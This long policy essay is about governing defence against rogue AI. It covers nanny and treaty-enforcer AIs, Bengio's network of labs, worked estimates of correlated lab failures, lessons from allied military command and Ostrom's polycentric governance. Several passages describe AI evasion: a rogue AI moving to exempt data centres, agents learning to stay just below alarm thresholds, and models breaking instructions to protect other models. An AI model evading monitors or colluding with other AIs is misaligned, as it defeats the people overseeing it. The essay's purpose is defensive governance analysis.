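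The developers would set the nanny's goals, and they might secretly make it obey only them. Goertzel replies that rivals who suspected this would probably capture the developers and torture them for the password. He adds that an open, international and democratic process would make secret control less likely. The second answer is better, because the nanny, once running, could protect its developers from their rivals.

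Goertzel also considers what would happen if someone found a fatal flaw in the nanny after people had switched it on and could no longer undo that decision, but his whole answer is "Oops." If the chance of an irreversible mistake were 0.1% per year, the chance of at least one over 200 years would be about 18%.

It's also unclear whether a nanny would be easier to build than the AI it is meant to delay. According to LessWrong's *Nanny AI*, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon argued that building a safe nanny would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of making a fully benevolent superintelligence. Goertzel thinks a nanny would be much easier to build, because it wouldn't have to preserve its goals while making itself vastly smarter. But he had in mind AI systems with goals that developers write down explicitly. He concedes that the task might be harder if developers only weakly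 understood how their system worked, which is closer to the position of companies training today's leading models.

### An AI that enforces a treaty

Governments could also write a treaty on AI and build an AI together to enforce it. Turchin and colleagues mention an "AI CERN", an international collaboration to create a nanny, named after the European physics laboratory. A treaty enforcer could have a narrower job, such as monitoring large computing centers and disconnecting any that broke the agreed limits. The parties would set the enforcer's goals in the treaty and decide how many of them had to agree to change it.

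Suppose five powers build the enforcer and it makes a serious mistake, which each power independently has an 80% chance of recognizing. If all five must agree to correct it, the chance that they will is about 33%. If three are enough, the chance rises to about 94%, but then three powers that want to break the treaty can also switch the enforcer off. If any one power can switch it off, a single power that wants to cheat can end enforcement.

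Getting the powers to join at the same time may be easier. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) discusses commitments that take effect only when enough parties have made them. For example, some US states have promised their electoral votes to the winner of the national popular vote, but only once enough other states have made the same promise. If an AI enforcer began work only after every major AI power had joined, none of them would have to fear being the first to give something up, a fear that helped defeat the Baruch Plan.

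AI could also make promises between governments more believable. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) suggests that AI agents could carry out commitments with complicated conditions, but warns that the ability to make credible commitments can also be used for harm. For example, a government could bind an AI to carry out a threat, even if doing so would hurt everyone.

*Treaty-Following AI* proposes a less centralized version. Each state would have its own AI agents, which would follow its instructions unless doing so would breach a treaty. No single system would then police everyone, and one state's agents might follow the treaty correctly even if another's misread it. But each state would have to check that its rivals weren't running other agents that ignored the treaty. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), on how a country with very powerful AI could reassure others, notes that current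 training sometimes fails to make AI systems behave as intended. So writing the treaty into an AI's instructions doesn't guarantee that the AI will obey it.

A jointly built enforcer would have the same problem, and each party would also worry that another had given it a hidden loyalty. To check, they would have to inspect its training data and code, which might also show them how to evade it. An enforcer that could disconnect a superpower's computers without that country's consent would be close to a singleton. A weaker one would be much safer if it made a mistake, but it would mostly detect violations and rely on governments for the harder job of acting on them.

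### Bengio's network of labs

Yoshua Bengio wants several labs, rather than one, to develop defensive AI. In *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (2023), he argued that humanity needs a backup plan because regulation will never be foolproof. He proposed that a group of democracies support a network of independent, nonprofit labs whose only mission would be to defend humanity against rogue AI. Governments would provide most of the money but would not run the labs.

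He wants several labs so that there is no single point of failure. If one country became a dictatorship, or one lab accidentally created a rogue AI, the others would have AI of similar ability to oppose it. This works only if the labs share their progress. Suppose the leading lab's AI has a strength of 5 and four others have a strength of 1 each. If the leader's AI goes rogue, the other four have a combined strength of only 4 to oppose it. If the labs had shared their work and all reached 5, the rogue AI would face a combined strength of 20.

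Bengio's rules would forbid the labs from using AI for military or economic dominance. The labs would keep secret their defensive methods and any discovery that made AI more capable, so that criminals or a rogue AI could not study them. They would still share safe applications, for example in medicine. An umbrella organization would coordinate the labs, set safety standards and perhaps pool computers and some funding. A link to the United Nations would help prevent a few rich countries from holding all the power.

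The plan has several gaps. The governments that paid for the labs would have the strongest motive to break the rule against dominance, and their national security agencies would help deploy the labs' work. In *Proposal for a Multilateral Network of Public Good AI Research Labs*, Bengio calls for strong governance with an international and democratic mandate, but he doesn't explain who would inspect labs that work in secret, or who would decide that one lab's AI had gone rogue and order the others to act. China would be outside the network and might see it as an alliance secretly building superior AI, which could start the arms race the rules are meant to prevent.

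Bengio also expected most rogue AIs to come from published research, so secret labs could stay ahead of them. But the agents that hacked Hugging Face in 2026 came from OpenAI, one of the leading developers. To defend against a rogue AI from such a company, the secret labs would have to match the company's best systems, at great expense, and might end up racing against it.

Since then, Bengio has focused more on what kind of AI would be safe to build. In 2025 he founded LawZero, a nonprofit developing what he calls Scientist AI. This system would try to explain the world and estimate how likely an action is to cause harm, without pursuing goals of its own, so people could use it to screen other AI systems' actions. The idea builds on his 2023 essay, which compared dictators to AI systems that settle on one interpretation of the evidence, and democracies to systems that weigh every plausible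 one. Scientist AI could make each lab in a network safer, but if they all relied on it, a flaw could affect every lab.

### Five labs or one

Suppose each of five labs has an independent 10% chance of producing a rogue system. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41%, and the chance that all five do is 0.1^5, or 0.001%. With a single lab, both chances are 10%. Having five labs instead of one therefore makes it about four times as likely that some system is rogue, but 10,000 times less likely that every system is.

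As with rival AGI projects, one lab is safer than five if a single failure is fatal, but five are far safer if a single success can protect everyone. The truth may be somewhere between these two cases. For example, if the sound labs win whenever they outnumber the rogue ones, humanity loses only when at least three of the five fail, which happens about 0.9% of the time.

These figures assume that the labs fail independently. Suppose instead that a tenth of each lab's failures come from a shared cause, such as a flawed training method that they all use. This shared cause occurs 1% of the time and makes every lab fail. The table shows the effect on networks of different sizes.

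| Number of labs | At least one fails, with a shared cause | All fail, if independent | All fail, with a shared cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 18% | 1% | 1.8% |
| 3 | 26% | 0.1% | 1.1% |
| 5 | 39% | 0.001% | 1.0% |
| 10 | 62% | 0.00000001% | 1.0% |

With five labs, the shared cause makes total failure about a thousand times more likely. Adding labs beyond the third barely reduces the chance of total failure, and each new lab is another possible source of a rogue system. Reducing the fraction of failures that come from the shared cause from a tenth to a hundredth would lower the chance that all five labs fail to about 0.1%, which no number of extra labs could do.

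The calculation also gives every lab the same 10% risk, though a single lab might be more careful. Turchin and colleagues point to the Manhattan Project, which gathered many of the best physicists and studied whether a nuclear explosion could set off a chain reaction in the atmosphere. Later programs elsewhere took more risks, and the Soviet Union exploded a bomb over its own troops. One wartime project is weak evidence, but the argument is reasonable. If the sound labs win whenever they outnumber the rogue ones, five labs lose about 1.6% of the time when the shared cause is included. A single lab would then be safer only if gathering the best people cut its risk from 10% to below 1.6%.

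### Networks without a single owner

By 2026 Goertzel was arguing for AGI that no one controls. In *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 1*, he objects that plans for a verified pause, such as Anthropic's, assume that AGI will need giant computing centers that inspectors can find. He is developing a system called Hyperon, which he hopes will reach AGI on large networks of ordinary computers with no central owner. If he succeeds, inspectors will have no small set of machines to watch. He has an obvious stake in this argument, and Hyperon has not yet overtaken the leading companies' models.

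Goertzel doesn't claim that decentralized AI is automatically safe. He thinks its safety depends on seven things:

- whether AGI needs giant computers
- whether people can see what it is doing
- how suddenly it improves
- whether someone can copy it and run it alone
- whether the whole network stays ahead of such copies
- whether attack is easier than defense
- whether those in charge are both well-meaning and competent

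The most obvious danger of open AI is copying, because a thief could copy the system and replace its good goals with bad ones. In *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 2*, Goertzel suggests splitting the part of the system that chooses its next step of reasoning into encrypted pieces on many computers. The computers would work out each step together, without any of them ever holding the whole part. For example, if 100 computers held pieces and any 60 could work out a step, a thief who captured 59 couldn't run a copy.

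Goertzel acknowledges that an authorized group could still misuse the system, that one attacker could pose as many participants, and that someone might learn to imitate the network by watching its answers for long enough. The protection would also be weak at first. Where attackers have the advantage over defenders, as they may with engineered diseases, even a much less capable copy could do enormous harm.

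Such a network also has a weakness as a defense, because a hundred computers with a hundred owners can together form one AI. If that AI has learned the wrong goals, the whole network has them, and many owners would have to cooperate to correct it. Goertzel considers it an advantage that nobody could stop a decentralized system, but that would be a serious disadvantage if the system were misaligned.

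*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) argues that AGI may first appear as a "patchwork" of agents, none of which is an AGI by itself. For example, one agent might search for news, another extract figures from company documents, a third analyze them, and a fourth combine the results into a financial report that none could have written alone. A guardian might not recognize such a threat, because testing each agent separately would not reveal what the group could do.

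Tomašev and colleagues propose four layers of defense, though many of the measures don't exist yet. Agents would trade services in a controlled market, with automatic circuit breakers that slow or stop activity when it looks dangerous. Each agent would have to pass safety tests before entering. People and software would monitor the market for collusion and sudden jumps in ability. Outside institutions would add legal liability, insurance and international standards. They think interactions between agents may be easier to govern than the hidden reasoning of a single AGI. But they expect advanced agents to learn to stay just below any fixed alarm threshold, so they want changing thresholds that the agents can't see.

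The layers are reliable only if they mostly fail for different reasons. If each of the four layers independently misses 10% of attacks, all four miss one attack in 10,000. But if the safety tests, the monitors and the AI judges that settle contracts all used the same model, one trick might get past several layers. The market would also need some central infrastructure, and a misaligned AI or a powerful group that took control of it could use the safeguards against the people they were meant to protect.

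### What has to differ

The labs therefore need to differ in whatever causes them to fail. Five labs that adapt the same base model can inherit the same flaw, even if they are on different continents. For their failures to be independent, the labs would need to train their own models with partly different data and alignment methods, and run those models on different software and chips. They should also have different auditors and funders, because labs that all depend on one government could receive the same bad order. At least one safeguard, such as staff who can physically cut the power, should not rely on an AI's judgment.

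This conflicts with Bengio's plan, because the labs must share their progress to remain equally strong, and a lab may copy a mistake along with an advance. As a compromise, the labs could share warnings, test results and discoveries that make AI more capable, while each chooses its own way of making its systems safe. They would then repeat some of each other's work, and some would probably be less safe than others. The compromise still seems worthwhile, because each lab could work to lower its own risk, but adding more labs doesn't reduce a risk they all share.

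Current models from different developers seem to share weaknesses, such as failing in coordination games and tending to break instructions to protect other models. Similar training probably explains part of this. But two models can share a weakness and still fail on different occasions, and the five-lab calculation depends on how often they fail together.

Testers could measure how often the same attacks succeed against two labs' systems. Suppose they try 1,000 attacks on both systems, and 100 succeed against each. If the systems fail independently, about ten attacks should succeed against both. If 60 do, an attack that succeeds against one system has a 60% chance of succeeding against the other, and the second lab adds much less protection than it appears to. Bengio's umbrella organization could run such tests before relying on any two labs as separate defenses.

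## How do allied states share a military command?

If one lab in Bengio's network built a rogue AI, someone would have to direct the other labs against it without gaining lasting power over them. Allied states have had a similar problem in wartime. Their armies often fight better under one commander, but governments don't want to give a foreigner control of their soldiers. Since 1918, allies have mostly solved this by lending a commander some authority over their forces and keeping the rest of that authority themselves.

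### The crisis of March 1918

For most of the First World War, the Allies on the Western Front had no common commander. According to Agnew's *Coalition Warfare*, each army took orders from its own government, and generals settled disagreements by negotiating. In November 1917, after a disastrous Italian defeat, the Allied leaders created a Supreme War Council of prime ministers and military advisers. The council could propose changes to the generals' plans but couldn't give the generals orders.

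The council wanted a common reserve of about 30 divisions that could go wherever the Germans attacked. This was about a seventh of all British, French and Italian divisions, according to the Department of the Army's *United States Army in the World War 1917-1919* (1948). A committee led by the French general Ferdinand Foch would decide how to use the reserve. But in early March 1918 the British commander, Douglas Haig, refused to contribute any divisions. He and the French commander, Philippe Pétain, had agreed to help each other directly instead.

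On March 21 the Germans attacked and nearly destroyed the British Fifth Army. Three days later, Pétain told Haig that if the attack continued, French troops would fall back to the southwest to protect Paris. This would have opened a gap between the two armies. Haig, who had helped block the common reserve, now asked London for a supreme commander who could overrule Pétain.

The private agreement failed because both generals needed the same troops at the same time. Each could sincerely promise help while he expected to have divisions to spare, but Pétain was also responsible for Paris. Two countries that promise to lend each other computers during an AI attack might face the same problem if the AI attacked both.

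On March 26, at Doullens, the British and French governments made Foch responsible for coordinating their armies. He soon complained that this gave him authority only during a battle, so he couldn't prepare for the next one. On April 3, at Beauvais, the two governments and the United States gave him the "strategic direction of military operations". The national commanders kept tactical direction of their own armies. Foch could decide where to attack, for example, and Haig would decide how his divisions would carry it out. Foch received the title of commander-in-chief later that month.

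The American commander, John Pershing, had resisted Allied requests to use his soldiers as replacements in British and French units. On March 28 he offered Foch everything he had while the emergency lasted. But at Beauvais he insisted that the agreement name the American army alongside the British and French armies, although most of its troops were still training or serving with the Allies.

### The right of appeal

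The Beauvais agreement also limited Foch's power. *Ferdinand Foch's Appointment as Allied Supreme Commander, 3 April 1918* records that each national commander could appeal to his government if he thought Foch's instructions put his army in danger.

At a meeting in early May, the British prime minister, David Lloyd George, called this "a very important reservation," according to *The Diplomatic Liaison Officer with the Supreme War Council (Frazier)*, an American diplomat's report to Washington. At the same meeting, Italy accepted the Beauvais terms only for its troops in France. On the Italian front, Foch could coordinate but not command. The Italian prime minister said he would accept Foch as supreme commander there too if British, French and American armies came to fight beside the Italians.

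Haig and Pétain both used their right of appeal. According to Greenhalgh (2011), in *Marneschutz–Reims and Second Marne, July 1918*, the British government upheld the unified command but reprimanded Foch and told him to inform the British before he moved troops. The French government ruled against Pétain and decided that he had to obey Foch's orders.

The right of appeal did not paralyze the command, although the generals used it during a crisis. It may even have strengthened Foch's authority, because a general who had lost his appeal had little excuse to disobey. Agnew points out that the governments could in theory have pulled their armies out of the war, but no disagreement went that far.

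Foch stopped the German offensives and began a series of attacks in July that led to the armistice in November. Agnew suggests that if the Allies had united a year earlier, they might have reduced the war's total casualties by a quarter. That's a guess, and he admits that American reinforcements and German mistakes also contributed to the victory. A shared commander can also commit several armies to a bad plan. In 1917, the British government secretly put Haig under the French general Robert Nivelle for one offensive, which failed so badly that French troops mutinied.

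### NATO's five levels of authority

NATO turned this kind of lending into a routine. Its members distinguish five levels of authority over troops:

| Level | Usual holder | What the holder can order |
|---|---|---|
| Full command | The sending state | Everything, including discipline, promotion, supply and withdrawal |
| Operational command | A senior allied commander | Missions, deployments and the regrouping of units; can delegate operational or tactical control |
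| Operational control | An allied commander | Specific missions, usually with limits on purpose, time or place; can't give parts of a unit separate tasks |
| Tactical command | A subordinate commander | Tasks for the forces under him, within a mission that a higher authority has set |
| Tactical control | A local commander | The movements needed for a task that someone else has assigned |

NATO (2024) explains that members traditionally give operational command to the Supreme Allied Commander Europe, who directs the alliance's military operations. Only this level of command lets a commander rearrange the forces to suit a mission. No allied commander receives full command, so the troops still belong to the member states.

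Suppose the Netherlands sends a battalion of 600 soldiers to protect the roads of one province for six months. The battalion takes orders only from Dutch officers until a fixed moment called the transfer of authority. The Dutch chief of defense then gives operational control to the allied commander, a German general, in a message that lists the battalion's purpose and limits. NATO notes that the rules for these transfers can vary by country.

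The general can now order the battalion to guard a bridge this week and escort a convoy the next. If the convoy passes through a French colonel's area, the general can give the colonel tactical control of the battalion for two days. The colonel can then tell the Dutch which road to take and when to stop, but he can't send them on a raid.

The general can't give one of the three companies a separate mission unless the Dutch agree or have given him operational command. He also can't send the battalion to another province, keep it for a seventh month or punish a soldier who disobeys. The Dutch still pay and supply the battalion, and a Dutch officer holds a "red card", the right to refuse an order that breaks his government's limits. The Dutch government can also bring the battalion home early, and its allies have no authority to keep it, even if they are furious.

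### National caveats in Afghanistan

Governments often set caveats, which are limits on how an allied commander may use their troops. Caveats caused serious trouble in Afghanistan, where NATO led an international force from 2003 to 2014. According to Carleton University's *NATO in Afghanistan*, the political scientists David Auerswald and Stephen Saideman studied the problem through more than 250 interviews with senior officials.

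Some governments kept their soldiers out of dangerous or offensive missions, and others limited where their soldiers could go. German troops, for example, mostly had to stay in the north, while much of the heaviest fighting took place in the south.

In *NATO at War* (2014), Auerswald and Saideman explain that NATO makes decisions by consensus, but a reluctant member can agree to an operation and then limit its part by staying out, choosing what to send, or placing restrictions, called caveats, on the troops it sends. Domestic politics influenced which governments used these options. In countries such as Germany and the Netherlands, several parties had to agree on a deployment, so a reluctant party could demand limits. An American president or a British prime minister with a majority had fewer people to satisfy. Saideman (2009) also argued that caveats reflected deep disagreements about when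 to use force, which better military procedures could not have resolved.

Saideman and Auerswald describe in *Comparing Caveats* how the restrictions made the alliance less effective and created resentment. The restrictions, along with limits on troop numbers and shortages of equipment, eased the pressure on the insurgents.

Suppose a commander has ten battalions from ten countries and wants to send five of them to attack a stronghold in another region. If four governments don't let their battalions leave their own region, and three of the other six don't let theirs take part in attacks, he can send only three. No single government caused the shortage, and each may think its own caveat is reasonable.

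But caveats leave the commander worse off only when a government would have sent its troops without them. If the seven countries that restricted their battalions would otherwise have stayed at home, the commander would still have three battalions for the attack but nobody to hold the areas that the other seven now guard.

NATO took command of an air campaign over Libya in 2011, although Saideman had thought in 2009 that bitterness over Afghanistan made the alliance unlikely to agree soon to another operation outside its own area. Most members took no part in the strikes, so the alliance again acted by letting reluctant states do less.

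In a defense against rogue AI, a government might let a common commander disconnect commercial data centers but exempt hospitals and military networks. An AI that learned about the exemptions could move to the exempt computers, so the government would need to guard them more closely and be ready to disconnect them itself. Keeping the exemptions secret might help for a while, but an AI could discover them by watching which computers stayed connected.

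### Wartime command in South Korea

South Korea first put its forces under an American general in 1950, during the Korean War. It took back peacetime control in 1994, but an American commander would still direct South Korean troops in a war. That commander leads the Combined Forces Command, which the two countries set up in 1978, and takes guidance from both governments.

The allies agreed in 2007 to transfer wartime control as well, but they have repeatedly delayed it. Since 2014 the transfer has depended on conditions, such as South Korea's ability to lead the defense, rather than on a fixed date. Anadolu's *South Korea reiterates push to finalize target year* (2026) reports that South Korea wants control back before President Lee Jae Myung's term ends in 2030.

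The OPCON transfer is in the second of three stages. During their 2026 exercise, the allies finished assessing whether the future command was fully operational, but they have not set a target year for the transfer, according to Bahk (2026), in *Seoul expects substantive progress on OPCON transfer at early 2027 defense talks*. They had planned to discuss the transfer at their annual defense meeting but postponed the meeting until early 2027, which officials blamed on scheduling. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Delayed security talks expose alliance rift* argues that the delay reflects a deeper disagreement. Seoul fears being drawn into a conflict between the United States and China, while Washington fears losing the freedom to use its troops in Korea.

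Under the current plan, a South Korean general would lead the combined command, with an American as his deputy. *Korea's role in combined command set to grow after OPCON transfer* (Bahk, 2026) reports that the allies have not settled what authority he would have over American forces. The United States has found it easier to command another country's army than to put its own under foreign command, much as Pershing did in 1918.

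South Korea's experience suggests that states may struggle to take back authority while the threat continues. North Korea has built nuclear weapons since South Korea and the United States began discussing the transfer of command, so South Korea has to become stronger just to stay equally ready. Kim (2026), in *Beyond sovereignty*, argues that waiting has become dangerous. The United States now promises more limited help, and South Korea needs to be able to plan and run a war on its own. Its dependence partly resembles that of Athens's allies in the Delian League, although South Korea has kept a large army.

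The South Korean army still obeys its own officers. In December 1979 a group of South Korean generals moved units assigned to the Combined Forces Command into Seoul to seize power, without asking its American commander, whose formal authority couldn't stop them. This suggests that a joint command can't be relied on to prevent coups in its member states, but it also shows how hard it would be for a foreign commander to turn an ally's soldiers against their own country.

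### Would the same limits work for AI defense?

Foch and the American commanders in Korea had authority for a stated purpose and answered to politicians from the member states. Governments could withdraw the troops they had lent, and the commanders never came to rule those states.

An AI defense command could have an equally narrow purpose. For example, its members could authorize it to disconnect copies of one named model at 12 listed data centers for 72 hours. If the commander then ordered staff at the data centers to shut down a newspaper's website, they would know that he had exceeded his authority. They would find this much harder to judge if his mission were to "protect humanity from misaligned AI", especially if he also decided which AI systems were misaligned.

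A command created for a narrow purpose may still last a long time. Foch's task ended when Germany was defeated, but someone could always build another misaligned AI. Member states would need laws that made the command's powers expire, because they couldn't rely on victory to end them.

Withdrawal also takes time. Foch's divisions needed days to move, so a government could hear an appeal before much had happened. If an AI command disconnects a data center every ten minutes and a government needs six hours to decide an appeal, the command will have disconnected 36 centers by then. Member states could accept this for easily reversible actions, but require the owner's government to agree before the command does anything permanent, such as destroying computers.

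Using the red card would be faster than appealing to the capital, because the officer who holds it is already at headquarters. Each member could keep someone there to check orders before its own data centers carried them out. If the orders came too quickly for people to read, a member could use its own AI to check them against the member's caveats. That AI should not be a copy of the command's model, since both could then make the same mistake.

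Governments could save more time by creating the command in advance. The Allies fought for more than three and a half years before they appointed Foch, and people might not have even a week to organize against a rogue AI. The Combined Forces Command plans and trains in peacetime, but its American commander takes control of South Korean troops only in war. An AI command could likewise prepare and practice shutdowns while each member kept control over whether to carry them out. Members would also have to agree beforehand on who could declare an emergency, because otherwise the commander might declare one himself.

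### Lending a model

A government that recalls 600 soldiers leaves the allied commander with 600 fewer. If it lends him a defensive AI and later asks for the weights back, he can return them and keep a copy. The government may never know whether he deleted every copy, so withdrawing an AI offers much less protection than withdrawing troops.

Each member could run its model on its own computers and let the command send requests to it. The member can then withdraw by refusing to answer. But it might do so during an attack because it wanted the computers for itself, as Pétain wanted his divisions to defend Paris. A rogue AI could also cut the member's connection to the command.

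Members could instead share the weights and keep control of most of the chips, which can't be copied as weights can. Suppose five members each lend the command 100,000 chips and the command owns another 50,000. If all five withdraw, it keeps about 9% of its chips. It still has the model but can run far fewer copies. If it owned 500,000 chips, it would keep half of its computing power after everyone left. A limit on how many chips the command can own would therefore protect its members better than a promise to delete the weights. The limit would have to be strict, because even a few copies of a very capable model could be dangerous.

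Allies also have one less reason to refuse to cooperate when they can copy what they contribute. Haig didn't want to give divisions to the common reserve because they couldn't guard his own front at the same time. A country that lends a copy of its defensive model still has the model at home. It might still refuse for fear that its allies would study the copy or use it to attack the country that lent it.

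### Who would be above the commander?

The members of the Supreme War Council could decide together what Foch was allowed to do, though the council could not fight a battle itself. NATO's commanders answer to a council of member governments, and the commander in Korea answers to two governments. A shared command against misaligned AI would need a similar body to set its mission, approve its plans and dismiss a commander who exceeded his authority. Politicians couldn't meet every time the commander needed a decision, so they would have to approve many of the possible responses in advance.

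The members of an AI command would also need to know what was happening. In 1918 each government had its own general at the front, who understood Foch's orders and could explain why one was dangerous. Each member would need its own experts, with access to the same data as the commander and enough computing power to test what the commander told them.

The hardest part may be finding states willing to join. Britain, France and the United States were already fighting the same enemy, and even they accepted Foch only when defeat seemed close. The United States and China see each other as rivals, and each might suspect that a common command would help the other. They might still accept an arrangement like Italy's. A commander could direct the response at jointly owned data centers and only coordinate what each country does at its own.

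## What can overlapping authorities do without a center?

Rival states that won't accept a common commander may still be able to defend themselves together through polycentric governance, in which several independent decision-making centers adjust to one another under shared rules. The idea comes from an argument about American cities. Many reformers complained that a typical metropolitan area had too many towns, counties and special districts, and wanted to merge them into one government. Vincent Ostrom, Charles Tiebout and Robert Warren published a reply in 1961, which Ostrom (1991) reprints in *The Meaning of American Federalism*.

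They called the merged government Gargantua. They thought it could run harbors, airports and mass transit well, but might take two or three years to improve a sidewalk, even if the residents were paying for it. They believed that separate governments could also work as a system if they took account of each other when competing, made contracts together, and had some way to settle conflicts. Whether the governments in a particular place did so was a question for research.

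In *Beyond Markets and States*, Elinor Ostrom (2010) quotes the original definition, in which governments settle their conflicts through "central mechanisms". The 1991 reprint of that definition has "mediating mechanisms", but the difference may not matter much. Even the classic example of government without a center relied on one for some purposes. When water suppliers in southern California quarreled over the same underground basins, they went to the state courts, which could bind them all.

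The right size for a government depends on the problem. Pasadena could not control its smog alone because the air moved around the whole region, so counties and then the state of California took over more of the work. A rogue AI that can move between countries poses a similar problem of scale.

A small government can also buy a service without giving up control of it. After the city of Lakewood incorporated in 1954, Los Angeles County began selling new cities a police package of one car on continuous patrol and its supporting staff. Each city decided what to buy, and could run its own police or look for another supplier. Similarly, a small country could pay a larger one to test AI models and still decide which models to allow.

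Such an arrangement would need more than one possible supplier, though. Los Angeles built the region's first major aqueduct and made neighboring areas join the city if they wanted the water. This caused so much resentment that a group of communities formed a joint water district to build the next aqueduct. A country that was the only source of defensive AI could set terms like those of Los Angeles.

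### Small police departments

Reformers also expected large police departments to provide better service for less money. In *Community Control and Governmental Responsiveness*, Ostrom and Whitaker compared two small, poor black villages near Chicago with three similar neighborhoods in the city. One village had four full-time and 15 part-time officers, the other had six full-time and five part-time, and each had a police budget of about $40,000 a year. Chicago spent about $573,000 policing each neighborhood, more than 14 times as much, and paid its officers at least twice what the villages' full-time officers earned.

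The researchers surveyed about 500 residents. On seven measures of residents' experiences, such as whether they had been victims of crime, the villages did about as well as the city on four and better on three. Residents also rated the police in eight ways, and the villages did about as well as the city on four and better on the other four.

This was a small study, and it compared total budgets, not spending per resident. People may also rate officers they know more favorably. But larger studies had similar results. Elinor Ostrom and her colleagues studied police in Indianapolis, Chicago and St. Louis, and other researchers repeated the work in Grand Rapids and Nashville. They found no case in which a large central department outperformed smaller ones that served similar neighborhoods.

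The two villages' small departments relied on the county sheriff for investigations and laboratory work. In a study of 80 metropolitan areas, police were most efficient where many departments patrolled the streets but only a few ran the radio systems and crime laboratories. An AI defense could divide the work the same way, with staff at each data center watching for strange behavior and a few shared laboratories examining suspicious models.

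Police patrols are an easier case than AI, however, because a burglar missed by one village's police doesn't put every other town in Illinois at risk. Local control can also be weaker than it looks. *Re-Evaluating Community Policing in a Polycentric System* argues that community policing, in which officers work closely with residents, has often been ineffective because of the interplay between federal, state and local agencies. If one government pays for most countries' AI inspectors, those inspectors may likewise follow its priorities.

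### Fishers, farmers and forests

Elinor Ostrom also studied people who share a resource that they can use up, such as a fishery, a forest or an irrigation system. She first looked for particular rules that made these arrangements last, but the rules that worked varied too much from place to place. She then looked for broader patterns and found eight, which she called design principles:

- clear boundaries around the resource and its users
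- rules that fit local conditions and match each user's costs to the benefits
- a say in changing the rules for most of the people they affect
- monitors who are users themselves or answer to them
- penalties that start low and rise for repeat offenders
- quick, cheap ways to settle disputes
- a government that recognizes the users' right to make rules
- several layers of organization when the resource is part of a larger system

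Cox, Arnold and Villamayor-Tomás reviewed more than 100 studies that tested these principles. According to Ostrom, two thirds of the studies confirmed that lasting arrangements mostly follow them and failed ones don't.

Most of the principles could apply to AI. For example, inspectors who answer to every member country would be more trustworthy than inspectors who answer to one. Penalties that start low are less suitable. They make sense for a company that files an incident report late, but if a company lets a dangerous AI escape, there may be no chance to punish a second offense more harshly.

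Experiments help show when people can restrain themselves without an outside authority. In one game, eight players could each put tokens into a shared resource that paid less as more people used it. The group earned the most if it put in 36 tokens in total. Game theory predicted that selfish players would put in 64, and players who couldn't talk put in even more. When they could talk face to face, they often agreed on a limit and kept to it, although nobody enforced their promises. Groups that also chose their own system of fines did best, earning about 90% of the maximum.

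Outside rules can protect a shared resource less well than conversation among the people who use it. Researchers in Colombia ran a similar game with villagers who depended on forests. In five villages, the players could talk between rounds. In five others, the researchers imposed the ideal limit on everyone and gave each player a one-in-16 chance of inspection in each round. Players under the limit took more from the forest than those who could talk.

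This is encouraging for voluntary agreements between AI companies, but the players learned after each round how much the whole group had taken, so they knew if somebody had cheated. An AI company can't easily tell whether its rivals have secretly started a larger training run.

In 2010 Elinor Ostrom applied this work to climate change in *Polycentric systems for coping with collective action and global environmental change*. She argued that people should not wait for a single global treaty, because cities, companies and families can already reduce emissions, and often benefit directly. A family that insulates its house saves money on heating. Many separate efforts also let people learn what works.

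Some AI safety measures have the same kind of local benefit. A company that protects its model weights from terrorists also protects them from competitors. But while every ton of carbon dioxide that a city avoids helps a little, whatever other cities do, stopping a rogue AI from finding computers is closer to a weakest-link task, which one careless country can spoil for everyone.

### Subsidiarity and the yellow card

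Polycentric governance leaves open which authority should do what. The European Union has a rule for this called subsidiarity. Under Article 5 of the Treaty on European Union, the EU may act in areas where it shares authority with its member states only if they cannot achieve the goal well enough themselves and the EU can achieve it better because of the action's scale or effects. The same article also forbids the EU to do more than the goal requires.

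National parliaments can object within eight weeks if they think a proposed law fails these tests. Each parliament has two votes. If objections reach a third of the votes, currently 18 of 54 across the 27 members, the body that made the proposal must review it, a procedure known as the "yellow card". For proposals on police and criminal justice, a quarter of the votes is enough.

Between 2009, when this system began, and 2024, parliaments reached the threshold three times. They objected to proposals on the right to strike in 2012, a European public prosecutor in 2013, and the pay of workers posted abroad in 2016. The European Commission withdrew the first proposal, though it denied that the proposal broke the rule, and kept the other two. A yellow card can therefore force the Commission to explain itself, but the Commission can still keep its proposal.

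Members of an AI defense organization would probably want a stronger card that blocks a new power until the organization wins a second vote. They could use it on permanent changes, such as a right to inspect more kinds of data centers, but it would be useless against an order to disconnect a data center immediately.

### A level for each task

The police studies suggest dividing the defense by activity, and the two tests in Article 5 help to decide what must move upward.

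| Task | Level | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Developers and countries watch their own systems; a shared center compares reports | Local staff notice more, but only someone with all the reports can see a pattern across borders |
| Decide | Each country for computers on its territory; members together if it fails to act | It knows which hospitals and banks need the computers, but its neighbors share the danger |
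| Carry out | National agencies and data-center staff | They have access to the switches, and a distant center would add delay |
| Build defensive AI | A few jointly funded laboratories | Most countries can't afford it, and all can use the result |
| Enforce rules | National inspectors; a joint body sets minimum rules and can penalize countries | Developers could otherwise move to the country with the weakest rules |

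Deciding whether to act against an AI is the hardest task to assign. Suppose a rogue AI is running in a data center in a country whose government doubts the evidence. The other members can't wait for that government to change its mind, but if they can overrule it whenever they disagree, it has no real power to decide. A reasonable compromise might give the government six hours to act, after which a large majority of members could cut the data center's connections to their own networks. They could do this from their own territory, without sending anyone to shut the data center down.

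### Leakage, forum shopping and blurred responsibility

The classic objection to separate authorities is leakage, in which a harmful activity moves to wherever the rules are weakest. Vincent Ostrom and his coauthors saw the same problem with air pollution. A town that made its factories pay for cleaner air would put them at a disadvantage, so each town could use the others' inaction to excuse its own. They concluded that such problems need an arrangement covering all the towns, with sanctions if necessary.

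Strict countries can limit leakage by controlling access to their customers. Suppose safety rules cost a developer $50 million a year, and it could avoid them by moving abroad for $20 million a year, saving $30 million. If it earns $200 million a year in profit from customers in strict countries, and those countries ban products from developers that break the rules, it would lose far more than it saved by moving. This works only on developers that want to sell something, so it would not stop a government laboratory or a company that used its best models only in its own research.

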